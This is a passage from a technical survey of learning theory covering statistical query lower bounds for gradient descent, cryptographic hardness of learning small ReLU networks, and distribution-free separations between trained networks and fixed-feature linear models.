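Theorists have since found some hierarchical targets that repeated kernel methods can learn efficiently without backward correction. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) studies a polynomial of degree q applied to a hidden polynomial of degree k. One kernel regression learns the hidden polynomial from about dᵏ examples, and another learns the outer one from a number of examples that does not depend on d. A single kernel method needs about d^(kq) examples. The method in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse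 functions* (2025) retrains a kernel method repeatedly, using the derivatives of the previous predictor to reweight the data, and learns hierarchical polynomials with a bounded leap exponent.

Tabanelli and colleagues use spectral estimates to get a similar result for a target that composes two quadratic maps, with no small α between the layers. If their recovery conjecture holds, their layer-by-layer method should need about d^2.5 examples when there are √d intermediate features, compared with d⁴ for kernels. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error dropped near the predicted number of examples.

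Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, identify conditions under which layer-by-layer training is enough. The output must be correlated with the lower-level parts of the target, a lower layer trained on the labels must not overfit to the higher-level parts, and the next layer must be able to use the features that the lower layer learns. They prove that these conditions hold for a kind of random grammar in which a label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and so on for L levels, with m possible expansions per symbol. A deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time learns the label from about m^L examples. With s = 2, L = 10 and m = 4, the input has 1,024 symbols and m^L is about a million. Researchers had conjectured that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples, which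 here is about 10⁶¹⁶, but this lower bound remains unproved.

According to Ren and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li's class does not satisfy the condition on overfitting, which is why it needs backward correction and what they call a "highly specialized algorithm". They present their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so this does not prove that layer-by-layer training fails on the class.

A learner can also avoid the problem if it receives labels for the intermediate features, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's learner gets only the final output. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves that with these labels, layer-by-layer SGD on residual networks can learn hierarchies whose depth is polynomial in d, far beyond o(log log d). In one of his examples, a person who labels a picture as a car also labels its wheels and windows.

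The most direct test of backward correction uses a new target. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, start from a forward method that *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) introduced. Going up one layer at a time, it keeps the directions whose values, or squared values, are most correlated with the labels. Their target is an increasing function of

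Q + Z·S.

Here Q and Z depend on features that the forward method can find, while S is +1 or −1 depending on two blocks of hidden features, V and W. The forward method looks for these hidden features by averaging the product of the label, a V feature and a W feature. That average is exactly zero because Z is equally likely to be positive or negative, which cancels the effect of S. It stays zero whatever function the learner first applies to the labels.

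Once the upper layer has learned Z, the learner can multiply the label by Z. Ignoring the outer function, this gives QZ + Z²S. Since Z² is never negative, the effect of S no longer cancels, and V and W become detectable. In the simulations, joint gradient descent found V and W, while the forward method and layer-by-layer gradient descent missed them. With √d features in each block, Dandi and colleagues predict that the visible features appear at about d^2.5 examples and the hidden ones at about d³. The second rate depends on an assumption about the strength of the signal from the upper layer.

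This supports the claim that upper layers can reveal lower features that a forward pass misses. But the depth is constant, so the example gives no super-polynomial separation, and it shows failures only for specific layer-by-layer methods. It also weakens the idea that only gradient descent can do the correcting, because Dandi and colleagues' method finds V and W with a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass, computing singular vectors instead of training the hidden layers by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, a convolutional version that used 5,000 pictures came within 0.15 percentage points of the forward method with 50,000. On the largest training sets, it closed about half the gap between the forward method and joint gradient descent.

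None of these results decides whether layer-by-layer training or repeated kernels can learn Allen-Zhu and Li's own class in polynomial time.

### The theorem at a million dimensions

The kernel exponent in the theorem is unbounded but grows very slowly. Squaring d adds only 1 to log₂ log₂ d. The table gives the exponent 2^(L−1) for two choices of L, rounded down. Both choices grow slightly too fast for the theorem, which requires L = o(log log d).

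| d | log₂ log₂ d | Exponent if L = log₂ log₂ d | Exponent if L is half that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 4.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 10¹² | 5.3 | 16 | 2 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 8.4 | 128 | 8 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 11.7 | 1,024 | 16 |

At d = 1,000,000, the kernel bound of C(d, 2^(L−1))/1000 examples is about 500 million for L = 2 and about 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ for L = 4. Four layers would be infeasible for a kernel method because the exponent is large at that d, not because it grows with d. A polynomial separation with a fixed exponent of 8 would give the same number.

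The proof does not guarantee a gap at a million dimensions. With the smallest constants allowed, C = 3 and C₁ = 2, the second layer can have two neurons only if d is at least 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so at a million dimensions every layer of the target has one neuron. The more general version of the theorem requires α₂/α₃ to be at least (ln d)⁸, which is about 1.3 billion at this size, so the third layer would contribute almost nothing.

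The upper bound for the network is also large. For L = 3, with the hidden constants set to 1, it is about 3 × 10²³ examples, not counting any factor for accuracy. The kernel bound applies to methods that use up to about 4 × 10¹⁹ examples, so the two bounds do not show that the network needs less data.

On the kernel side, the proof guarantees a squared error of order α_L²·(log d)^(−2^(L+2)). For L = 3 and d = 1,000,000, the second factor is about 10⁻³⁶. The kernel theorem also requires L ≤ (log log d)/100, so even with base-2 logarithms, L = 2 requires d to be at least 2^(2^200), a number with about 5 × 10⁵⁹ digits.

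## What gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time

In the separations so far, gradient descent was faster than kernel methods. But gradient descent also has super-polynomial lower bounds. The proof treats training as a series of queries about averages over the data, and it uses the same inequality as the counting argument for kernels.

### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in 1993 to find learners that tolerate wrong labels. The learner sends queries to an oracle instead of seeing examples. Each query consists of a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ > 0. The oracle may return any number within τ of the average of φ(x, f*(x)) over the input distribution, including the one least helpful to the learner. An SQ learner is efficient if it runs in polynomial time and 1/τ is at most polynomial for every query.

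For example, the query φ(x, y) = x₃y measures how strongly the third bit correlates with the label. If the true value is 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the answer can be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51. Someone with real data can answer this query by averaging over about 1/τ² examples, which is 10,000 here. Random label errors do little harm. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the average of x₃y shrinks to 0.8 times its original value, and the learner can correct for that.

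Training with squared error fits this model. If h is the network's output and ∂h its derivative with respect to one parameter, the corresponding entry of the gradient is

2·(average of h·∂h) − 2·(average of y·∂h).

*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first average does not involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without the oracle. The second is a correlational query of the form y·g(x). A network with P parameters therefore makes P queries per step. If each derivative has an error of about τ, the network learns no more about the target than it could from the oracle's answers.

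Other losses can lead to queries that use y in other ways. With ±1 labels and a known input distribution this adds nothing, because every φ has the form

φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), where b(x) = (φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1))/2,

and the average of a(x) is the same for every target.

### Counting queries

Suppose the class contains N orthonormal functions with values ±1. For each correlational query, let the oracle return 0 if the true correlation is within the tolerance of 0, and the true correlation otherwise.

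1. By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations of a query function b with the N targets add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² targets have a correlation above τ with b, and for all the others the oracle answers 0.
2. After Q queries, at most Q/τ² targets have produced an answer other than 0. For every remaining target the learner has received the same zeros, so it outputs the same predictor f̂.
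3. If f̂ has values between −1 and 1, it has a correlation above γ with at most 1/γ² targets.

A learner that reaches a correlation above γ on every target therefore needs

Q ≥ τ²(N − 1/γ²).

If N is super-polynomial while 1/τ and 1/γ are polynomial, then Q is super-polynomial, even if the learner can do unlimited computation between queries. For example, there are 2.6 × 10²³ parities of 10 bits out of 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, a learner needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ queries to predict every one of them with 55% accuracy. A network with a million parameters would need 260 billion gradient steps, with derivatives as accurate as can be estimated from a million examples at each step.

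### Parities and Gaussian elimination

The query bound is exponential in d for the class of all 2ᵈ parities on uniform inputs, but Gaussian elimination learns this class in about d³ operations.

To see how, write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1. A product of signs then becomes a sum modulo 2, and the label is s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d, where sᵢ is 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 otherwise. With three bits, inputs 110, 011 and 111 with labels 1, 1 and 0 give the equations

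s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, since −1 and 1 are the same modulo 2. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of bits 1 and 3. In d dimensions, d + 10 random examples determine s with probability above 99.9%.

Gradient descent is super-polynomially slower than Gaussian elimination on this problem. But elimination combines individual examples exactly, so a few wrong labels can ruin its result.

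Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove an explicit version for networks of polynomial size. Their result covers any architecture and any starting weights that do not depend on the target, with each gradient computed over the whole input distribution. For large enough d, gradient descent needs at least 2^(d/10) steps to reach accuracy 1/2 + 2^(−d/10) on a random parity. The theorem caps the learning rate and the derivatives at 2^(d/10), and it requires Gaussian noise of variance at least 2^(−d/10) in every step. At d = 1,000 that variance is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Noise this small in the labels would not stop Gaussian elimination, because rounding the labels would remove it.

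For parities of k bits, they show that this kind of training succeeds in polynomial time if and only if k stays constant as d grows. With more helpful inputs or targets, such as biased bits or staircases, gradient descent can learn parities with growing k.

### Networks that simulate other learners

Abbe and Sandon also prove that, for any polynomial-time learner, some polynomial-size network reaches almost the same accuracy when SGD trains it on one example at a time. This result seems to contradict the lower bound. A polynomial-time procedure constructs the network's architecture and starting weights without knowing the target, and one such network learns parities.

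A simplified picture shows why single examples matter. Suppose the network's output is currently 0 and includes a term w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. On one example, the derivative of the squared error with respect to wᵢ is −2yxᵢ, so an SGD step adds a multiple of yx, the label times the input, to the weights. The rest of the network can be a circuit that performs Gaussian elimination on the stored values. With a very large batch, the step adds a multiple of the average of yx, which is close to zero for a parity of two or more bits.

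Goel and colleagues note that, because SGD can simulate every efficient learner, an unconditional lower bound on SGD that holds for all networks would prove P ≠ NP.

Whether SGD can do more than statistical queries depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) cap every derivative at 1 in absolute value and round it to a multiple of ρ. Let b be the batch size. If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learner that uses examples. If bρ² is above a constant times log(TP/δ), then T steps on a network with P parameters achieve no more than statistical queries with tolerance ρ/8, up to an extra error of δ. The last column of the table leaves out the constant and the logarithm.

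| Bits of precision | ρ | SGD can simulate any learner if b is below | SGD is no stronger than queries if b is well above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0039 | 32 | 6.6 × 10⁴ |
| 16 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8,192 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The average over a large batch differs from the average over the whole distribution by much less than ρ, so rounding hides the difference. In a small batch, a single example changes the average enough to be detected despite the rounding. For example, the average of a 0/1 quantity over 64 examples is a multiple of 1/64, so an answer of 0.049 that is accurate to within 0.005 must stand for 3/64.

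A learner can use such exact counts to extract a whole example. It counts how many examples in the batch begin with a certain string of bits. If exactly one does, further counts on the same batch give its other bits. If several do, the learner extends the string by a 0 or a 1, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and continues with a fresh batch. Abbe and colleagues' formula implies that about 100 million batches are enough to extract 1,010 examples of 1,000 bits with a failure probability of 0.1. The learner can then use Gaussian elimination to find the target function from these examples.

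Batches of 256 with 16 bits of precision are well within the range where simulation is possible, so limited precision does not explain why ordinary networks fail on uniform parities at these settings. The explanation must involve the network itself, and Abbe and Sandon study several conditions that rule out their own construction.

If the starting weights are random, independent and identically distributed across input bits, the symmetry argument for kernels carries over, and failure on a random k-bit parity implies failure on each particular one. This argument still relies on noisy gradients from large batches. A conjecture would remove that requirement. It states that polynomially many steps of gradient descent or SGD fail even without noise if the squared correlation between the target and the output of a randomly initialized network, averaged over initializations, is super-polynomially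 small.

They do prove a bound for SGD on single examples if the network is stable, meaning that small changes in the weights do not change its behaviour abruptly. Let M be the size of the network and η the learning rate. Let p be the probability that one of the first three derivatives of the loss exceeds B somewhere near the path of training. With a little Gaussian noise in the starting weights and in each step, the accuracy on parities after T steps is at most

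1/2 + 2p + O(T·M⁴B²η²/d),

plus a term that is exponentially small in d if T is polynomial. If T is proportional to 1/η, the last term shrinks along with η, so slow training ends up with an accuracy of at most about 1/2 + 2p. The noise is of order η^1.5, much smaller than the steps themselves. Without the limit B, a network could use steep derivatives to multiply its effective learning rate by any factor.

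SGD also fails to learn parities if it updates too few weights per step. With O(log d) bits per weight and at most 2^(d/24) steps, it fails when it updates o(d/log d) weights per step, but updating on the order of d weights per step is enough.

### One hidden layer with Gaussian inputs

Parities of random bits are an artificial target. Goel and colleagues found a family of functions that small networks can compute but gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian.

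Pick a set S of k coordinates. The target has one neuron for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of signs w on S. The neuron computes σ(⟨w, x_S⟩/√k), where x_S lists the coordinates in S, and its outer weight is the product of the signs in w. For k = 2 and the ReLU activation, the four neurons add up to

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

This has the same sign as x₁x₂, and its size is √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. (With ReLU, k should be even, because for odd k above 1 the neurons cancel out.)

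Flipping the sign of a coordinate in S flips the sign of the output, and flipping any other coordinate has no effect. If S and S′ are different sets of k coordinates, some coordinate belongs to only one of them. Flipping that coordinate's sign reverses the sign of the product of the two targets but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the product averages to zero. This gives C(d, k) orthogonal targets, as many as there are k-bit parities. For k = 10, each target network has only 1,024 neurons.

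For targets with m = 2ᵏ neurons, there is a tolerance of the form d^(−Θ(log m)) at which any learner restricted to correlational queries needs at least d^Ω(log m) queries. If m is polynomial in d, with k proportional to log d, the bound becomes d^Ω(log d). The bound holds for gradient descent with squared or logistic loss on polynomial-size networks of any architecture, including those in the lazy regime.

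The proof guarantees only that each target has norm at least e^(−O(k)), which is one over a polynomial in d when k is of order log d. The error that gradient descent fails to reach may also be that small, so the theorem is weaker than it looks.

The restriction to correlational queries also matters because other SQ algorithms can apply nonlinear functions to the labels. Some use this to learn the Hermite polynomials of a given degree quickly, even though these form a large orthogonal family, much as label transformations help with a single hidden direction. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by using random ±1 labels whose probabilities depend on the network's output. With these labels, every SQ learner needs d^Ω(log m) queries, even to beat random guessing by 1/p(m) for a certain polynomial p. Independently, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a stronger bound for correlational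 queries, exponential in the number of neurons.

These results help explain why earlier guarantees for one-hidden-layer networks typically require the neurons' weight vectors to be nearly perpendicular or the outer weights to be positive. Goel's targets have overlapping weight vectors, and half of their outer weights are negative.

### Monotone DNFs

For DNFs with negations, a query bound under uniform inputs follows from parities, because a DNF with s terms can compute the parity of about log s bits. Monotone DNFs cannot compute these parities, and exact orthogonality is impossible for them because a monotone function is correlated with every bit it depends on. The bound that Foroughmand-Araabi and colleagues proved in November 2026 uses covariance instead.

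Draw the target H at random from a family of functions with values 0 and 1, and let the oracle answer each query with its average over the family whenever the tolerance allows. Let V be the variance of H(x) over the family, averaged over inputs x, and let κ be the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of H. A learner that makes Q queries with tolerance τ reaches an error of ε < V with probability at most

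4Qκ/τ² + κ/(V − ε)².

The first term bounds the chance that the oracle has to depart from the average answers. If it never has to, the learner's output does not depend on the target, and the second term bounds the chance that this output is accurate. For N equally likely parities, κ is 1/(4N), so the first term is Q/(Nτ²), which matches the count above.

The hard targets are ORs of B copies of one monotone function, each applied to its own block of bits and true with probability about 1/B. The OR is true on about 63% of inputs, so V is about 0.23. A random shuffle assigns the bits to blocks. Foroughmand-Araabi and colleagues design the function so that, among inputs where it is false on a block, any t of the block's bits look almost independent. Queries therefore give very little information about which bits belong together, and κ is at most about B^(−t/2). The number of terms is B^(O(log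 t)). Since t/2 grows faster than log t, the required value of Q/τ² grows faster than every fixed power of the number of terms as t increases.

In the final theorem, the targets have d^o(1) terms, and any SQ learner that reaches 1% error must satisfy Q/τ² = d^ω(1). The theorem also answers a question Valiant raised in 2009 about a model of evolution in which selection compares random mutations by their average performance. Monotone DNFs cannot evolve in that model, because anything that can evolve there can also be learned with correlational queries.

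### A bound on every polynomial-time algorithm

Query bounds do not rule out learners like Gaussian elimination. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) rule out these learners too, under a cryptographic assumption. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels have no noise, and the target is a polynomial-size ReLU network with two hidden layers. They prove that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such networks to within a squared error of 1/poly(d), then a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm can solve learning with rounding (LWR).

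LWR is a close relative of the LWE problem behind Vardi's theorem on juntas. The secret is a list w of n whole numbers modulo q. For a random list x, the label is the dot product ⟨w, x⟩ modulo q, rounded to one of p levels. With q = 16 and p = 4, a dot product of 7 becomes 7 × 4/16 = 1.75, which rounds to level 2. The task is to distinguish such labels from random ones. LWR replaces LWE's random error with rounding, so the label is an exact function of x and the learning problem has no noise.

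A network with one hidden layer can compute the LWR label, because the label depends only on the dot product ⟨w, x⟩, which takes polynomially many values. The remaining step is to move from whole numbers to Gaussian inputs, using an idea of Daniely and Vardi from 2021. It is easiest to follow for bits:

1. Replace each bit by a random positive number with the size distribution of a Gaussian, and give it a plus sign for 1 and a minus sign for 0. The resulting list z is exactly Gaussian, and its signs encode the bits.
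2. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 as a coordinate of z crosses zero. It uses a steep ramp instead.
3. A second part of the network sets the output to 0 whenever some coordinate lies on the ramp. This part does not involve the secret, so anyone can convert the original examples into correctly labelled Gaussian ones.

Daniely and Vardi's version adds two hidden layers. Chen and colleagues add only one, but their network has size d^Θ(m) for some slowly growing m. They restore polynomial size by padding the input to d^m coordinates. A polynomial-time learner for the padded problem takes slightly more than polynomial time in the original d, so the assumption has to rule out slightly super-polynomial attacks on LWR.

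Chen and colleagues also prove an unconditional bound for statistical query (SQ) learners by starting from parities instead of learning with rounding (LWR). These learners need d^ω(1) queries or a super-polynomially small tolerance. The bound covers every kind of statistical query, unlike Goel's bound for real-valued targets. Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had shown that no such bound can hold if every two functions in the class differ almost everywhere. In that case one exact label identifies the target, and a learner can use a query to get one digit of the target's position in a list of all the functions. This argument doesn't apply to the networks of Chen and colleagues, because those networks all output 0 on a shared part of the input space.

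Chen and colleagues show that deeper networks, of some constant depth, are hard to learn to within a small constant error even when the learner can choose the inputs. Their result relies on either LWE or a standard assumption about discrete logarithms.

The question was still open for networks with one hidden layer and no noise when they wrote. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that learning such networks is hard under another lattice-based assumption, but only when the labels have a small amount of Gaussian noise. As with juntas, the hardness appears only when the target grows with d. A 2020 algorithm by Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka learns bias-free ReLU networks of any depth in time polynomial in d when the network size and allowed error are fixed.

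### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Chen and colleagues assume that no quasi-polynomial attack exists for LWR, which is also a lattice problem.

However, the algorithm needs more structure than plain LWE has. In plain LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients. In Ring-LWE, a structured version, one list of n coefficients produces n equations by shifting the list and changing the sign of entries that wrap around. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that earlier practical attacks essentially ignored this structure, whereas the new one exploits it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that Ring-LWE and its generalization Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

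The LWR problem of Chen and colleagues has no such structure, since each x is an independent random list, and their theorem concerns classical computers. The assumption therefore stands, because CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones.

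This evidence applies to LWR only indirectly, because CIRG's statement is about lattice systems in general and does not mention LWR. The best known proof that LWR is as hard as LWE requires q to grow with the number of examples. Chen and colleagues fix a polynomial q and then allow any polynomial number of examples, so in their setting LWR is only conjectured to be as hard as LWE.

Even a quasi-polynomial attack on LWR might not invalidate the result. Chen and colleagues point out that any fixed, slightly super-polynomial lower bound on the time to solve LWR is enough. If the best attack took n^(log n) steps, one could still assume that LWR takes more than n^(log log n) steps, which would rule out polynomial-time learners for two-hidden-layer networks.

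A separate group of classical attacks came from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives a running time of 2^(O(N/√log N)), where N measures the size of the encoded problem. This is far slower than quasi-polynomial, so it does not threaten the assumption about LWR. It comes closer to contradicting the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions, that no algorithm solves plain LWE with m unknowns in time 2^(o(m)). An attack on plain LWE in time 2^(m/√log m) would refute that assumption, though CIRG describes the known attacks as attacks on structured lattices. Such an attack would not refute Vardi's weaker assumption, which only excludes running times of 2^(O(m^(2/3))).

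## Separations that hold for every input distribution

Each separation so far uses a chosen input distribution, and often depends heavily on that choice, as it did for parities with biased inputs. Valiant's definition requires a learner to succeed under every distribution. Until the autumn of 2026, nobody had shown that a trained network could beat fixed features under that requirement, which left open the possibility that any class gradient descent learns under every distribution can also be learned by a linear predictor on fixed features.

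The inequality behind the counting argument also limits learners that make statistical queries. If such a learner learns a class quickly under every distribution, no distribution makes many of the class's functions orthogonal, so the counting argument cannot prove the lower bound for fixed features.

### Dimension complexity and sign-rank

The dimension complexity of a class H, written dc(H), is the smallest p for which there are features φ₁, …, φ_p such that every function h in H has the form

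h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_pφ_p(x)) for every input x.

The features must be the same for every h in H, but the weights may depend on h and can be arbitrarily large. If p is small and the features are quick to compute, standard algorithms for linear classifiers learn H under every distribution in time polynomial in p and d.

For example, let the inputs be the integers 1 to 1,000, and for each t in that range let h_t(x) be 1 if x ≥ t and −1 otherwise. The two features 1 and x are enough to express all thousand functions, since h_t(x) = sign(x − t + ½).

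We can also write a class as a matrix of ±1 entries, with a row for each function and a column for each input. The sign-rank of this matrix is the smallest rank of any real matrix whose entries have the same signs. Sign-rank equals dimension complexity because a matrix of rank p is the product of a table of weights with p columns and a table of features with p rows. The threshold matrix in the example has ordinary rank 1,000, but the matrix with entries x − t + ½ has the same signs and only rank 2.

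Lower bounds on sign-rank are hard to prove. Jürgen Forster proved the first strong one for an explicit matrix in 2002, as Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*. His theorem implies that all parities of d bits together need at least 2^(d/2) features, which is more than a million for 40 bits.

### The question posed at COLT 2026

At the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether distribution-free learning implies low dimension complexity. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, write out the two versions of the question:

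- **Queries.** Suppose that an algorithm makes Q statistical queries of tolerance τ, and that its expected error is at most some ε < 1/4 for every target in H and every input distribution. Is dc(H) at most C·Q/τ², for a constant C that is the same for all classes?
- **Gradient descent.** Suppose that T steps of SGD on a fully connected ReLU network with P parameters achieve the same error, again for every target and distribution. Is dc(H) at most C·P·T?

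Both right-hand sides roughly measure running time, since a query takes about 1/τ² examples and a step of SGD takes about P operations. Because C is a constant, a "yes" would mean that the dimension needed with fixed features is never more than a constant multiple of the running time. A polynomial separation would have been enough to refute this, such as a class whose dimension complexity grows like the square of the running time.

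Feldman and colleagues have to limit the second version to a "benign" network because Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks can learn parities under every distribution by simulating Gaussian elimination. In the first version, the learner does not know the input distribution. Patel points out that stronger separations were already known for learners that do.

### An OR of ANDs on separate blocks

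Patel showed in September 2026 that the answer to the query version is no. The input consists of m blocks of m² bits each, so d = m³. A target is an OR of m terms, and term i is an AND of literals from block i only. With m = 2 there are eight bits, and one target is (x₁ AND NOT x₃) OR x₆.

Each second list y of m³ bits defines one target in the class, whose term i is the AND of NOT x_ij over all positions j where y_ij = 1. Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov proved in 2010 that the matrix of these targets, with a row for each y and a column for each x, has sign-rank 2^Ω(m). So the class has dimension complexity at least 2^Ω(m), or 2^Ω(d^(1/3)). This lower bound is nearly tight, because the theorem of Klivans and Servedio on DNFs gives 2^(Õ(m)) fixed features that represent the whole class.

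For the upper bound, boosting means that the learner only has to find a conjunction that predicts almost as well as a term with an advantage of order 1/m. Striking out literals does not work here, because an example can have label 1 due to a term in another block, and the learner would then strike out correct literals.

Patel needs an agnostic learner, which guarantees an error at most η above that of the best conjunction even when no conjunction fits. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and Their Implications* (Diakonikolas et al., 2025) gives one that uses 2^(Õ(k^(1/3))) queries on k bits. The algorithm is for ORs of literals, but swapping 0 and 1 turns an OR into an AND. Patel runs it on each block with η = 0.01/m, then uses further queries to compare the m results and the two constant predictors. Boosting the best of them to 1% error multiplies the number of queries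 by only a polynomial in m. Each block has k = m² bits, so the total is 2^(Õ(m^(2/3))) queries, each with tolerance at least 1/2^(Õ(m^(2/3))).

The gap depends on both working block by block and using the 2025 algorithm. On all m³ bits at once, that algorithm would take 2^(Õ(m)) time, no better than fixed features. The previous best algorithm took 2^(Õ(√k)) time, which is also 2^(Õ(m)) for a block. According to Diakonikolas et al., this older bound is nearly the best possible for learners that make only correlational queries. Their algorithm improves on it by using more general statistical queries.

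If m = 1,000, an input has a billion bits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the query learner's running time is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the number of fixed features is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

For any constant c, the dimension complexity exceeds c times the learner's running time once m is large enough, and this is enough to answer the question. But both quantities are super-polynomial in d = m³, so neither learner counts as efficient. Padding the input with dummy bits fixes this. In the table, D is the padded input size, and constants and logarithms are again omitted.

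| m | Real bits m³ | Padded size D = 2^(m^(2/3)) | Fixed features 2ᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁷ | D⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | D¹⁰ |
| 8,000 | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | D²⁰ |

The learner's running time is now polynomial in D, while the number of features is D raised to a power of about √(log₂ D). With the logarithmic factors restored, the separation is still super-polynomial, and the dimension complexity is quasi-polynomial.

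### Training a network on the same class

Patel's learner is a purpose-built algorithm, but in October 2026 Barzilai proved that gradient-based training of a two-layer ReLU network learns the same class under every distribution, in about the same running time. Each hidden neuron reads one block, given as its 2m² literals, exactly m² of which are true for any input.

Training starts with a single step on the hidden layer. This step computes the gradient of the logistic loss on a batch of B examples and moves each hidden weight by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its gradient is zero. For this computation only, Barzilai adds independent Gaussian noise to every neuron's bias on every example. By chance, the noise leaves a small fraction of the neurons each active on only a few examples, all with label 1. Those examples determine the neuron's entire gradient.

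Suppose that a block has four bits and that such a neuron, with a positive outer weight, is on for the examples 1100 and 1001. The step adds 1 to the weight of every literal that is true on at least one of the two examples, which is six of the eight literals, all except NOT x₁ and x₃. Any input makes exactly four of the eight literals true, so the six weights contribute 4 minus the number of true literals among NOT x₁ and x₃. Apart from its small initial weights and its bias, the neuron now counts how many of the conditions "x₁" and "NOT x₃" an input violates. The striking-out algorithm for conjunctions would keep these same conditions after processing the two examples.

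If the few examples all satisfy term i, the neuron's list of conditions includes every literal of that term and perhaps some extra ones. For the term x₁ AND NOT x₃, a list built from only the example 1100 would also contain x₂ and NOT x₄, and the input 1001 would violate both although it satisfies the term. Barzilai proves that the batch very probably contains a set of order m²/r examples for which inputs that satisfy the term rarely violate more than r conditions.

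The output layer then has to build, from these counters, a function that is close to 1 where the term is true and close to 0 elsewhere:

1. Combining counters with different biases gives a function that vanishes on inputs with more than r violations.
2. For the remaining inputs there is a polynomial in the literals, of degree about √r up to a logarithmic factor, that equals 1 if the term is true and is close to 0 if between 1 and r of its literals fail. The neurons' small random initial weights supply this polynomial.
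3. Adding up these functions for all m terms, doubling the sum and subtracting 1 gives a number with the same sign as the target.

The hidden layer stays fixed after its one step, so finding the output weights is a convex problem, and SGD on new examples solves it.

The choice of r determines how wide the network must be. The noise selects a particular set of m²/r examples with a probability that is exponentially small in m²/r, up to logarithms, and the network must be wide enough for this to happen somewhere. A larger r makes this more likely but raises the degree of the polynomial, which requires a width exponential in √r. The exponents m²/r and √r are equal at r = m^(4/3). For m = 1,000, this gives r = 10,000, and both exponents are 100.

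The theorem bounds the number of operations by exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))) for any error ε < 1/4. Barzilai also states the result without a nominal input size. For every large enough running-time bound R, there is a class that the network learns within R steps and whose dimension complexity is at least R^Ω((log R)^(1/3)).

The logarithms make a large difference. If we set the hidden constants to 1 and ignore ε, the bound on the network's running time falls below 2ᵐ only when m exceeds about 130 million, which corresponds to inputs of about 2 × 10²⁴ bits.

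### How natural the training is

Barzilai describes the algorithm as natural. Theorists often train layers one at a time, and several earlier papers use noise injection. Still, the method is quite different from plain SGD on a fully connected network.

The network's wiring encodes which bits belong together. The comparison with fixed features is still fair, because the bound on dimension complexity also covers features built with knowledge of the blocks. But this proof requires the wiring. If every neuron read all m³ bits, the terms to balance would be m³/r and √r. They are equal at r = m², where the total is exponential in m, and the gap over fixed features disappears.

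The noise makes the hidden-layer step resemble an exhaustive search, with no gradual improvement in the layer. Almost all of the neurons are useless, and the width is exponential in about m^(2/3) so that every useful small set of examples activates some neuron by chance.

The labels also matter little in the first step. Barzilai's argument still works if we replace every label in that batch with +1, because it only uses neurons whose active examples satisfy a common term, and those examples already have label +1. A learner could therefore build the hidden features from unlabelled inputs and then fit a linear predictor. Fixed features fail on this class because they cannot adapt to where the inputs lie, which is a narrower limitation than being unable to adapt to the labels.

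Barzilai leaves open whether SGD without injected noise can achieve a similar separation. Zhang and colleagues' version of the gradient question, which concerns a fully connected network and plain SGD, is therefore still unanswered.

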